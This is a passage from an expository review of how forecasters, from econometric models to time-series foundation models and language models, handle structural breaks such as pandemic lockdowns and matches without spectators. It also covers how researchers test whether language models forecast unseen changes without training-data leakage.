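The factor sₜ multiplies the usual random shocks εₜ. It equals 1 before March 2020, takes a separately estimated value in each of the first three pandemic months, and then decays back towards 1. In effect, estimation divides each month's error by sₜ, so if sₜ is 20 in April 2020, an error twenty times the usual size counts the same as an ordinary error.

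They found that dropping the extreme months was acceptable for estimating the coefficients but not for forecasting, because a model estimated without those months badly understates uncertainty about the future. Allowing for that uncertainty is the repair in the table that keeps the forecast and widens the range, except that an autoregression also starts from the latest value. Its forecast for May 2020 would have started from 14.8% unemployment rather than the old average.

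Increasing a model's error variance to handle a very large shock assumes that the economy recovers from it in the same way as from a small one. That was doubtful in 2020. Unemployment took about four years to fall from 10% in October 2009 to 6.7%, but in 2020 it fell from 14.8% to 6.7% in eight months. Most of the people who lost work that April were on temporary layoff and expected to be called back. Forecasters who knew this had reason to predict a fast recovery. A larger error variance protects what the model learned about ordinary times, but it could not have supplied that reason because it does not explain the shock.

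### Adding a cause: mobility data

Adding a driver is the repair that can put a mechanism into the model. A forecaster that has learned how much less electricity a town uses when people stay at home can respond on the first day they do so, and again when they go out. But the driver must either be a cause of demand or keep the same relationship to the cause after the break. The movement of phones around a city, for example, has almost no direct effect on electricity demand. If people start walking in parks again while offices stay shut, measured mobility recovers but demand does not.

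The forecaster also has to estimate the effect of mobility from data. Before 2020, mobility varied mostly with weekends, holidays and the weather, so a forecaster who uses a coefficient from those years assumes that a lockdown resembles a very long holiday. If the forecaster estimates the coefficient during the lockdown instead, the model is no better at predicting the first drop in advance than one with a shifted intercept, though it may do better at the reopening.

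Petrungaro and Constantinou (2026), in *Econometric vs. Causal structure learning for time-series data*, show how hard it is to learn causal links from pandemic data. They applied four regression-based methods and eleven causal discovery algorithms to the same 866 days of British records, with 45 variables, to infer which past values influence which present ones. The results differed greatly in the number and stability of their links. Very few included a link from mobility to infections, although the purpose of the lockdowns was to reduce contact. When the methods could use values from further back in time, none of the links from mobility to infections passed a check that the data covered the interventions in question.

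Findings about infections may not apply to electricity, and some of the study's problems came from missing data. The walking index lacked about 28% of its values, and the index of journeys planned with the Citymapper app lacked about 37%. The study still gives good reason not to treat a variable as a mechanism merely because an algorithm selected it or because it improved the forecasts.

### Borrowing from places hit earlier

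Italy went into national lockdown a week before France, so Obst and colleagues used Italian data, in addition to the filter, to adjust their French model. They then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to those that had recently been more accurate, and this reduced the errors further.

Borrowing from a neighbouring country that has already undergone the intervention can produce a good first forecast without explaining why demand falls. The neighbour's drop in demand is a direct estimate of the effect. However, the effect may differ between countries, for instance because one heats its homes with electricity and the other uses gas.

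This repair would have worked badly in football. The other big leagues resumed about a month after the Bundesliga, and a forecaster that copied the German results would have expected visitors to have the advantage. Benz and Lopez estimated that home advantage in England and Italy did not fall at all that summer. Copying one league would have been a mistake partly because results from a few dozen matches are noisy. National electricity demand is much steadier from day to day, so a week of Italian data was better evidence of the effect of lockdowns than a month of German football was of the effect of crowds.

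Of the five repairs, only the added driver represents a cause, and only if someone chose it well. Borrowing uses evidence about an intervention's effect without explaining how the effect arises. The other three follow or discount the new data. All five can restore accuracy, so a forecaster that was accurate again by May 2020 may have modeled how the lockdown caused the change, or may only have stopped relying on February's data.

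### Foundation models for time series

Time-series foundation models, which have become common since 2024, are large neural networks trained on many series from many fields. Users can apply such a model "zero-shot", giving it the recent history of a new series to continue without further training. Its parameters stay fixed, but its forecasts change with the history it receives. It can therefore adapt to a drop in level much as a shifted intercept does, if it learned in training how series usually behave after a drop.

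Foundation models forecast ordinary data well. Tan Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, compared six of them with four conventional methods on 30 datasets, training the conventional methods on 2% to 100% of each series. The best foundation model won at every amount of data on 16 datasets. On eight others, a conventional method needed at least 20% of the data to catch up. On the remaining six, it needed no more than 5%. One of those six was FRED-MD, a collection of US economic indicators, where 21 months of data were enough.

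Those results provide little evidence of how models cope with breaks. FRED-MD begins in January 1959, so the 728 months in the benchmark end in August 2019, before the pandemic. In a ride-hailing dataset, the averaged series contained about 200 hours of constant values, which were zeros added to the source data in the COVID period. The researchers removed them because otherwise some training sets would have had no variation. That was sensible for their purpose, but a benchmark that ends before a break or omits the disturbed period cannot show how a model copes with it.

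They also tested whether further training on the series in question helps. It rarely did, and on short series it raised the error by up to 52%. Retraining such a model after a break could have the same problem, because data from the new conditions always start as a short series.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied real changes of regime in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?* They used speeds from road sensors in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, where traffic tends to flow at about 65 miles per hour or crawl at 10 to 20. They tested three foundation models on forecasts up to an hour ahead and scored free-flowing, congested and in-between periods separately. They compared the models with a simple table of what had followed similar speeds at the same sensor in the past.

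| Bay Area, one hour ahead | Three foundation models | Historical table |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all periods | 3.0–3.1 mph | 3.1 mph |
| Average error, transitions | 11.0–11.3 mph | 11.1 mph |
| Share of transition speeds inside the 90% range | 55–72% | 82% |

The average hides the failure because traffic flows freely most of the time. When a jam may be about to form, the speed an hour later is likely to be either high or very low. The models mostly predicted speeds in between, around 30 to 45 mph, and their ranges often excluded both likely outcomes. Widening the ranges helped only slightly. Wang and colleagues did better by replacing some of each model's simulated outcomes with draws from the sensor's own history, which raised the lowest figure in the table from 55% to 71%.

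Part of the shortfall arises because they labelled each period by the speeds that followed, which no forecaster knew beforehand. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will cover fewer than 90% of the periods that turned out to be difficult and more than 90% of the easy ones. The historical table's 82% is therefore a fairer benchmark than 90%. The models still do worse than the table, though one comes close on the Los Angeles data with 80%.

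Traffic jams are also a mild kind of break. They happen most weekdays, so the sensor's history contains dozens of them, and the fix that worked was to look up earlier jams in that history. Forecasters had no such history for a national lockdown or a season of matches without spectators.

### Can these models use news of a change?

The three models in the traffic study are older ones. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, tested seven newer models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 3.0, with a measure close to the response ratio. They strengthen one feature of a real series, such as its trend, and compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the correct answer:

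response error = √( Σ(forecast change − true change)² / Σ(true change)² )

A model scores 0 if it responds exactly to the change and 1 if it ignores it. If the forecast moves by the same share r of the true change everywhere, the score is |1 − r|, so, like the relative error, it does not show whether the response was too small or too large. TimesFM 3.0 was the most accurate model on at least five of the eight features in every set of tests. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy and response give different information about a model. On real data with a given feature, the models they chose by results on that feature beat those chosen by the overall leaderboard.

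In most of these tests the altered history already shows the stronger trend or season, so a good score means only that the model noticed the change. To foresee a change, the model would need information from a second series. Some newer models accept such inputs, for example a column that marks past and future public holidays. Zhang and colleagues check whether a model uses a second series by removing it and measuring how much the error grows.

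Even a model that uses such a column well would have gained nothing from it for the first ghost games, unless it had learned about crowds from other series during training, and few collections contain anything comparable. A column for spectators would have held 1 for every past match and 0 for the next one, so the history contained no information about the column's effect. Forecasters A, B and C had the same difficulty. A holiday column is different because the past data include many holidays. People had other sources in May 2020, such as research on referees and reports of earlier closed matches, but most of that evidence was in words, which these models do not read.

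## Testing language models on changes they have not read about

Language models learn from vast amounts of text, so they can use the kind of evidence that numerical models miss. This also means that the ghost games can no longer test current models. OpenAI lists 30 April 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. By then the results, the odds and nearly all the research on empty stadiums had been online for years. If the model forecast a home advantage of 0.13 goals for May 2020, it might have reasoned from the effect of crowds on referees or repeated Hegarty and Whelan's finding.

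Telling the model to answer as if it were May 2020 doesn't remove what it has learned since. A model trained only on older text could still be tested, but it would be several generations behind, so its result would be weak evidence about current models. If stadiums closed again, a current model could not have read the new results, but it could forecast them by copying those of 2020. The best test is a recent change that is unlike any earlier change with well-known results.

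### Keeping the results out of the test

The surest way to prevent leakage is to collect the forecasts before the results exist. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four language models with web search to estimate 16 US economic indicators every hour until the government published each figure. When they let the models continue for five days after publication, the estimates jumped to the official number, so a test run a few days late would have measured only whether the models could look up the answer.

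Over six months, GPT-5, the best of the four models, tied with a survey of professional economists on the study's main score, and there was no sign in three checks that the models were copying the experts. But because most of these indicators describe a month that is already over, and the models could search the news throughout, the study tests how well they update under ordinary conditions. To test foresight live, researchers would have to wait for a structural break and then for its results.

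A faster method is to use results that became public after the model's cutoff. Vivalt, whose forecasts of economics experiments are discussed above, did this with papers first released in 2026. Newer models have later cutoffs, which leaves fewer usable papers. She could test GPT-5.5 on 1,459 questions from 36 papers, but GPT-6 Astra on only 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. The cutoff can also be unclear. Anthropic gives two for Claude Opus 4.6, May 2025 for reliable knowledge and August 2025 for training data.

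A paper's results sometimes become public before the paper is released. Vivalt found earlier disclosures in seminar abstracts, presentation slides, a program report and possibly a press interview. She excluded every paper with a possible disclosure, even if it concerned only one of many results.

She also gave the models closed-book prompts, which contained the study plan and the questions but allowed no web search or other tools. The models could still have learned the results in training, so she asked them to report any they recalled. They reported none for the papers in her sample but did report results from some of the papers she had excluded, so the question can detect some leakage. It would miss a result that had shifted a model's expectations but that the model couldn't report.

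Vivalt also removed the papers that each model had forecast best, up to half of the sample, because a leaked result should produce an unusually small error. On the remaining papers, every model still beat a forecast equal to the average effect in the other papers. This check is demanding because it also discards accurate forecasts that did not depend on leaked results.

### Forecasts of randomised trials

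Vivalt started from the plans that researchers register before an experiment. Claude Opus 5 turned the plans into questions without access to the finished papers, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed the questions. This produced 14,103, but most had no matching number in the papers. After further screening, 1,459 remained. The results therefore apply to outcomes that researchers specified clearly in advance and then reported in a comparable form, which may be easier to forecast than other outcomes.

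She measured effects in standard deviations of the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome that half of people experience, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is five percentage points. The table gives mean squared errors for papers released since May 2026. The right-hand column subtracts the noise in the experiments, which was possible for 538 of the 862 questions.

| Forecast | Mean squared error | With noise subtracted |
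|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 | 0.015 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Average effect of the other papers | 0.035 | 0.032 |
| Zero | 0.040 | 0.038 |

Astra's relative error is about 0.38 when the no-change rule is a forecast of zero, so it removed roughly three fifths of the avoidable error. Leakage is unlikely to explain this, because Opus 4.6 was almost as accurate and its training data ended at least eight months before any of these papers came out.

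Some of the plans contained results from a pilot study, which would let a model forecast well without knowing anything about causes. The plan for an experiment on nursing home admissions, for example, reported racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points in its pilot. That paper and one on newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, which also had a pilot, supply 594 of the 862 questions. But Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, so they don't dominate the average. Without the papers that had pilot results, Astra's error was 0.023, against 0.038 for using the average effect of the other papers as the forecast.

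It is less certain that the models beat a good summary of past research. Vivalt compared their errors with those of forecasts she made for an older collection of development studies, where she predicted each study's result from earlier and later studies of the same intervention and outcome. Her forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.095, but the effects in the older studies were larger. After she rescaled the effects to the same typical size, the error fell to 0.035, and the difference from Astra was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12).

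The models' uncertainty estimates were also mostly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and for GPT-5.1, 65% of the time. Wider ranges went with larger errors, so the width of a range partly indicated how hard the effect was to predict.

Even so, this accuracy might not be enough for a change as small as the one in football. The measured drop of 0.128 goals is about 0.07 standard deviations of the goal margin. Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 0.1 goals, which is most of the difference between forecasters A and B. The comparison is rough because part of that error is noise in the experiments and most effects in Vivalt's sample were larger than the one in football.

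Trials also differ from historical breaks. Of the 39 papers Vivalt considered before the final screening, 37 used randomisation. The other two studied school phone bans and restrictions on buying sugary drinks with US food benefits. These two papers supply 49 of the 1,459 questions, and 14 of the 862 on which she tested Astra.

In a randomised trial, the treated and untreated groups live through the same months, so the effects of other events largely cancel out. The forecaster has to predict only the effect of the treatment. After a structural break, it also has to predict the effects of everything else that changed, such as the substitutions and the crowded calendar in 2020. Trials usually treat a small part of a population, whereas a national change gives everyone a reason to adjust, which was Lucas's concern. News of a break is also likely to be less detailed than a trial's registered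 plan, and Vivalt found that models generally forecast better when the plan was longer.

Trials do have the big advantage of providing many separate interventions. Twenty-one papers contain at least 21, while thousands of ghost games all involve the same one.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, simulated participants' answers rather than asking the model for the size of an effect. They had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would after seeing the material from a survey experiment, then compared the answers between conditions. Their archive contains 70 experiments with 469 effects. The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. An earlier version, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments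 Using Large Language Models*, put the correlation at 0.85. It remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted by the model's cutoff.

A high correlation shows that the model ranked the effects well, but not that it predicted their sizes correctly. A forecaster that predicted exactly twice every true effect would have a response ratio of 2 and a perfect correlation. GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. It also did worse on a second archive of 15 very large studies, though it still matched pooled expert forecasts.

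### Rule changes on a social network

A benchmark built on the Chinese social network Weibo comes closer to a historical break. Weibo lets users attach corrections, called annotations, to other people's posts, and its staff review them before display. Fan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *No Note Is an Island*, collected nearly three years of this activity and identified five changes to the rules:

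- In November 2023, Weibo let more users contribute and began showing several annotations on one post.
- In December 2023, it began telling users when it had approved an annotation, and showed annotations more widely.
- In April 2024, it updated its published rules.
- In May 2025, it began paying 5 to 50 yuan for eligible approved annotations.
- In October 2025, it added labelled responses from companies.

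For each change, the researchers asked whether four measures would rise, fall or stay stable. The measures were annotations submitted, active contributors, annotations displayed, and engagement such as likes and comments. They asked about the first two weeks and about days 29 to 90, which makes 40 questions. To decide the right answers, they fitted a statistical model to the earlier data and projected it forward as if the rules had not changed. They counted a measure as rising or falling if it differed from the projection by more than 20%. The forecasters received the announcement and the earlier data.

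| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 52% |
| Twelve people familiar with the system, on average | 50% |
| Always answering "rise" | 40% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39% |

Astra's lead is less impressive than it looks because the 40 questions amount to little more than five independent ones. Questions about the same rule change tend to share an answer. After the first change, for example, seven of the eight right answers were "rise". Someone who gave the same answer to every question about a change, and chose the most common right answer each time, would score 70%. One more good or bad guess about a change could therefore shift a forecaster's score by ten points or more. The human figure is also an average of twelve individual scores, and a majority vote among the twelve might have done better.

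All five changes predate Astra's cutoff, and the last period the questions cover ended more than three months before the cutoff, in January 2026. The researchers compiled the daily counts themselves, so those numbers were probably not in Astra's training data. But the data could have included the public posts, or reports about the effects of the payments. The human forecasters, who already used the system, may have remembered some of this too.

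Fan and colleagues decline to attribute the changes to the rules, because other things may have changed at the same time. In one case something else certainly did, because the second rule change came on 20 December 2023, in the middle of the later period they used to judge the first. A forecaster who correctly predicted the effect of the first change alone could therefore have been marked wrong.

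The researchers also tested whether the models could help forecast daily activity. Each model proposed settings for a simulation of Weibo's contributors. The researchers adjusted these settings to fit activity in the first 10 or 30 days after the change, then forecast the following 20 or 60 days. Averaged over the five changes, the correlations between forecast and actual daily activity ranged from −0.10 to 0.16 across models and measures.

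This is weaker evidence against the language models than it seems. The simulation produced smooth average paths, which can't follow daily ups and downs, and its design limited how well any proposed settings could perform. It also used data from after the change, so it tested updating. The simulation would still be little help to a platform deciding how many reviewers to schedule on a given day.

### Cancelling out what the model has read

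When a model's training data is certain to include the results, a researcher can try to cancel their influence by comparing two of the model's forecasts. *Who Saw It Coming?* (Stevanović, 2026) does this for US inflation in 2021, which averaged 6.9% by the paper's measure, far more than most forecasters had expected.

He gave Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT-4o the economic data available at four points in 2021 and asked for monthly forecasts. In one version of the prompt, the model took the role of an economist who had worked through the oil shocks and high inflation of the 1970s. In another, it took the role of one whose career began in the mid-2000s, and a neutral version mentioned no career. The data and instructions were otherwise identical.

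Let μ be the forecast a persona would give without leakage and λ the shift that leakage causes. The model's forecasts for the experienced (E) and young (Y) personas are then μ_E + λ_E and μ_Y + λ_Y. Their difference is

(μ_E − μ_Y) + (λ_E − λ_Y)

If leakage shifts both forecasts equally, however large the shift, the second bracket is zero and the difference measures only the effect of the persona. Each forecast still contains the leakage, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have forecast 2021 inflation correctly.

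| Data available in | Experienced | Young | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 points |
| April 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 points |
| October 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 points |

The main threat is that the two prompts may lead the model to draw on different training text. The experienced persona's prompt mentions the OPEC embargo and 1970s stagflation, which many later articles about 2021 also discuss, so it could make the model rely more heavily on text about 2021. Stevanović replies that the difference shrank over the year, whereas the influence of leaked results should have stayed constant.

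That reply is weak, because the forecasts are averages for the whole year. By October, nine of the twelve months were already known and identical for both personas. For the remaining three, the experienced persona forecast 5.9%, 5.5% and 5.2%, and the young one 4.6%, 3.9% and 3.5%. The average difference is 1.5 points, about the same as in January, so most of the apparent convergence comes from averaging in the months already known. His better argument is that the neutral prompt, which contains none of the suggestive words, always gave a forecast between the other two. This still doesn't rule out unequal leakage, since an experienced persona that drew more on later articles would also give a higher forecast than the neutral prompt.

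Both models had almost certainly read that inflation reached about 7%, yet neither persona's January forecast came close. A wrong forecast therefore can't prove that a model has not seen the result. The role and the supplied data may lead it to give a forecast typical of the time.

### Where a correct forecast can come from

Suppose a handball league announces that it will play next season without spectators, and a language model correctly forecasts that home advantage will halve. The model may have absorbed general causal knowledge from text, such as the idea that referees respond to noise, much as people learn most of what they know about causes from others. It may have found the closest earlier case, in football, and copied the result. Or it may have reasoned from this league's own features, such as its small halls and short journeys. These approaches can overlap, but they lead to different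 forecasts when the next case differs from the last.

A model's general knowledge can include slanted expectations. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 878 published findings where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results and one side was right. Average accuracy was 70% when the result matched the pro-intervention expectation and 60% when it matched the pro-market one. The tilt appeared in 17 models, though not in Claude Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, and it barely shrank when the researchers compared findings of similar estimated difficulty. A model with this tilt will forecast the effects of some policies correctly only because they happen to match its usual expectation.

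Analogy can produce a very good first forecast, but it fails when the new case differs in a way that matters. In Stevanović's study, a simple statistical model forecast 3.5% inflation for 2021 when fitted to all the data since 1960, and 6.2% when fitted only to 1973–1980. He argues that supply shortages and rising commodity prices already suggested the 1970s as a comparison in December 2020, but that comparison is easier to choose with hindsight.

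In *EconCausal*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025) extracted 10,490 findings from economics and finance papers and asked 19 models whether a given cause raised an outcome, lowered it, had no significant effect or had mixed effects. In one task, the model also received a finding about a similar cause and outcome in another setting. For example, it might be told that a subsidy raised insurance take-up in a Chinese province, and then have to predict the effect of a subsidy in an American insurance exchange. The two studies had found different effects in 124 of the 415 pairs.

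| What the model received | Accuracy when the two effects agreed | Accuracy when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 83% | 56% |
| An unrelated finding | 79% | 52% |
| The related finding | 88% | 44% |

A related finding improved the models' predictions when it suggested the right answer, but did more harm than an unrelated finding when it suggested the wrong one. The models were clearly using it as a precedent. This is reasonable on average, because copying the related finding would have been right 70% of the time. But the gains and losses cancelled out, so the models were no more accurate overall with the finding than without it. They apparently had trouble telling when the difference between the settings mattered.

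These averages include some very small models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 81% of the pairs with different effects, so not all language models have this weakness. When a cause had no significant effect, the 19 models' average accuracy was 19%. A model that often makes this second kind of error would do badly in a test of structural breaks, where some of the removed causes have no effect.

Many of the findings in *EconCausal* were probably in the training data. The commercial models could recall the bibliographic details of a question's source paper 23% of the time, though the researchers found no reliable link between recalling them and answering correctly. On papers published after a model's cutoff, accuracy was about five points lower for commercial models and one point higher for open ones. Leakage therefore seems to explain little of the performance, but the models only had to give the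 direction of an effect, which is a lenient test.

There is less evidence that models work through the case at hand. *Automated Social Science* (2024) describes a system in which language models propose causal relationships for social situations, such as an auction, and then test them by simulating the participants. When asked to predict the effects directly, the language model was good at predicting their direction but not their size, even when given the proposed causal structure. Its predictions were much better when it also received the fitted causal model, which included the estimated strength of each link. Like Forecaster E, the language model had the correct causal structure but lacked accurate coefficients.

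Vivalt told the models to consider the relevant literature in one prompt and to weigh several scenarios in another. Neither prompt systematically improved the forecasts. The models may already have been doing both, or the instructions may have changed their explanations more than their forecasts.

### Paired prompts

A researcher can separate these possibilities by giving the model two prompts that differ in one causal detail. The altered-news check for the ghost games worked this way, but a language model that had memorized the real results could reproduce them despite the alteration. Using a new or invented case avoids that problem.

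Suppose a platform like Weibo, where staff review corrections before they appear, announces that it will pay for each approved correction. The table lists some ways to alter this announcement, each of which leaves the rest of it the same.

| Detail changed | What should happen to the forecast |
|---|---|
| The payment covers only corrections approved last year | The rise in submissions should almost disappear |
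| The platform pays for every submission, approved or not | Submissions should rise more, and a smaller share should win approval |
| The platform also halves its review staff | Submissions should still rise, but fewer corrections should appear |
| The announcement comes out on a Tuesday instead of a Thursday | Nothing should change |

The first alteration is the most useful because it removes the incentive to write anything new while leaving nearly all the words in place, including the mention of money. A model that only matched the announcement to earlier payment schemes would still forecast a surge. The last row is a placebo. The researcher should average several runs of each prompt.

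*EconCausal* includes a similar test. Lee and colleagues kept the two settings fixed and gave the model three false versions of the earlier finding, each with a different direction of effect. The prediction changed between versions in 49% of cases. But this test changes the reported evidence, not the cause itself, and a sensible forecaster should give some weight to a finding it has no reason to doubt. Stevanović's personas similarly change the forecaster's background rather than the economy.

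As with the altered news, nobody can observe the result of an invented change. Experiments solve this problem because each condition presents the same situation with one detail changed, and researchers measure the result of each. Ashokkumar and colleagues in effect gave GPT-4 paired prompts of this kind and compared its forecasts with real people's answers. When the detail changed, the forecasts moved in the right direction, but usually too far.

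Vivalt's collection could support a stricter version of the test. Some of the trials had several treatment groups, so a researcher could choose two groups that differed in one detail and compare the forecast difference between them with the measured difference. Anything that shifted both forecasts equally would cancel out, including some kinds of leakage. These differences would often be small compared with the noise in the experiments, so the test would need many pairs of groups.

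The test should also include interactions, where one cause changes the effect of another. The ghost games are an example, because the crowd changes how much playing at home is worth. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to replicate 154 psychology experiments and recovered 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. Interactions are usually harder to detect in human experiments too, so some of the original findings may have been wrong. Models newer than GPT-4 may have closed the gap, but checking this requires scoring main effects and interactions separately.

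## Building an artificial break when history offers none

A researcher who builds a break chooses what changes, knows the right answer, and can repeat the test as often as they like, without waiting for a government to close the stadiums. But the test contains only the complications they thought to include, whereas much of the argument about the ghost games concerns the other changes that came with them.

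### Training without the strongest storms

One way to make a break is to hide part of history from the forecaster. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts the atmosphere six hours ahead and then uses that forecast as the input for the next one. Stronger tropical cyclones have lower air pressure at their centres, so the researchers removed from the 1979–2015 training data every sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This took out roughly all storms of Category 3 and above.

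Removing the strong storms cut the training data by a quarter, so the researchers made a control set by removing a quarter of the samples at random while keeping all the strong storms. They trained five models on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018–2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa.

The models whose training data included strong storms forecast the test storms fairly well, even the models with the smaller training set. The models trained without strong storms predicted that the test storms would almost stop strengthening near the 988 threshold and barely get below 980. When the forecast began with a storm already past the threshold, these models predicted that it would weaken. Yet they were as good as the others at forecasting everyday weather, weaker storms and the paths of the strong ones, so the failure did not show up in the usual accuracy scores.

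Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data for one ocean at a time. Models trained this way still forecast that storms in that ocean would intensify, often to well below 970 hPa, though less accurately than models trained on everything. Winter storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but their physics is different, and including them in the training data did not help. What the models learned therefore carried over from one ocean to another but not from weak storms to strong ones. If football forecasters behaved the same way, they would learn more about empty stadiums from closed matches in a foreign league than from small crowds in their own.

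A follow-up supports this reading. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the Dubai area in 12 hours, nearly twice the area's highest figure in the training data of current AI models. The model GraphCast still forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) points out that similar storms had brought as much rain to other places. When the researchers trained GraphCast further on data with the rain from those storms capped at 30 mm, its Dubai forecast fell to just above 30 mm. This is weaker evidence than the 2025 experiment, because capping not only withholds heavy rain but also gives the model false examples, from which it could learn to predict less rain from any such storm.

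Other studies from 2026 disagree about how well AI models forecast extremes in general. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* based its conclusion on tests of models that issue a single forecast. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the record* that such a test is biased. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 degrees. The best single forecast is 40, which is two degrees too low if the high reaches 42, even though the forecaster made no mistake. Van Velthoven and colleagues instead tested four AI models that forecast a range of outcomes, using local records set in 2022. The models beat the leading physics-based system on record heat and cold at almost every lead time and margin, but their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. However, a record for one place may be ordinary weather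 somewhere else, so this result does not show that the models can extrapolate.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that the best of three newer models predicted cyclone positions better than the physics-based system for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But that model still tended to underestimate peak winds, even though its training data included strong storms.

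The closest thing to a repeat of the 2025 experiment uses a model that generates rainfall. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, removed the 96 most extreme storm periods in southeast Texas from training, including Hurricane Harvey. The model then generated 32 storms from the opening rainfall of each one. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the generated storms came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its peak intensity. The model went beyond its training range, which FourCastNet could not do. However, the researchers had set it to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecaster would have had to predict that the storm would be extreme.

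None of these studies retrained a forecasting model without strong cyclones, so the 2025 result still stands for the model and storms tested. Sun and colleagues expected other AI weather models to share the weakness, but that has not yet been tested in the same way.

### Detours for a taxi model

A researcher can also leave the training alone and change the situation in the test. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections. Each model predicted the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Nearly 100% of the predicted turns were legal.

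That score is easier to get than it sounds. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without seeing the board, would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They then forced the taxi off the model's chosen route. The streets stayed the same and every forced turn was legal, so a model with an accurate map and a reliable sense of its position could have found a new way. But performance broke down. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by each model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

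Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside one of these models and came to a different conclusion, that the map was largely there. They studied the model trained on random routes, which Vafa and colleagues had found the most accurate. They could recognise 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy from its internal activity. When they activated the pattern for one intersection and supplied a turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of the streets tested.

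The model failed to track its own position. In the detour test, a program replaced the model's choice three times in four with the legal turn the model rated least likely, and the model made an illegal turn on 26% of rides. The forced turns left the taxi far from its destination many moves into a ride, which almost never happened in training. In that situation the model's signal for its current position became weak, though the forced turns did not directly scramble its internal map. Strengthening that signal made illegal turns much less likely. The model also made illegal turns on 8.5% of long rides with no forced turns.

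This model still breaks down under detours, but that is no longer good evidence that it lacks a map. The models that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes may be different. The case resembles that of Forecaster E, which had the right causes and still forecast wrongly. It suggests that any test with a designed break should also include a control that reproduces the unusual conditions accompanying the break, here long rides far from the goal, without the break itself.

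### Changing genes in the laboratory

Biologists can create hundreds of physical breaks by raising or suppressing the activity of chosen genes, then measure how the other genes respond. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) used such experiments to test five foundation models for cell data and two other deep-learning models.

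In one dataset, experimenters had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then forecast the other half. The baseline forecast for each pair added the effects of its two genes. If raising one gene increases some measurement by 2 and raising another increases it by 1, the baseline forecasts an increase of 3 for the pair. This rule cannot represent interactions between genes, so a model that had learned anything useful about them should have beaten it, but none of the models did.

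The researchers also tested the models on genes whose manipulation was absent from the training data. These experiments suppressed genes, which is closer to removing a cause. None of the deep-learning models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a forecast that suppressing each gene would have the average effect of suppressing the others. If many manipulations disturb cells in much the same way, that average is a decent forecast, and a model can look impressive by reproducing it. The average serves the same purpose here as halving does in the football example.

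These experiments have a big advantage over the weather and taxi tests because the outcome comes from living cells and includes complications that nobody designed. But they are expensive, and their measurements are noisy. The result applies to the models available at the time, and newer models would have to be tested against the same simple rules to extend or overturn it.

### Simulated series

Simulation is the easiest way to get data from a known process, but many simulations used to compare forecasters contain hardly any breaks. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, generated 7,200 series from nine known processes to compare Google's foundation model TimesFM-3 with classical methods. The series did not exist before the study, so no model could have memorized them. Only one of the processes has a break, in which the level jumps by ten times the standard deviation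 of the noise, and the other eight follow the same rule throughout.

Even that jump comes 70% of the way through the history the forecasters receive, so it tests how well they update after seeing a break. Ebrahim and colleagues explain that no method could forecast a break in the period being scored. That is true when forecasters have only the series, but one who had heard about a simulated stadium closure could forecast the break it would cause.

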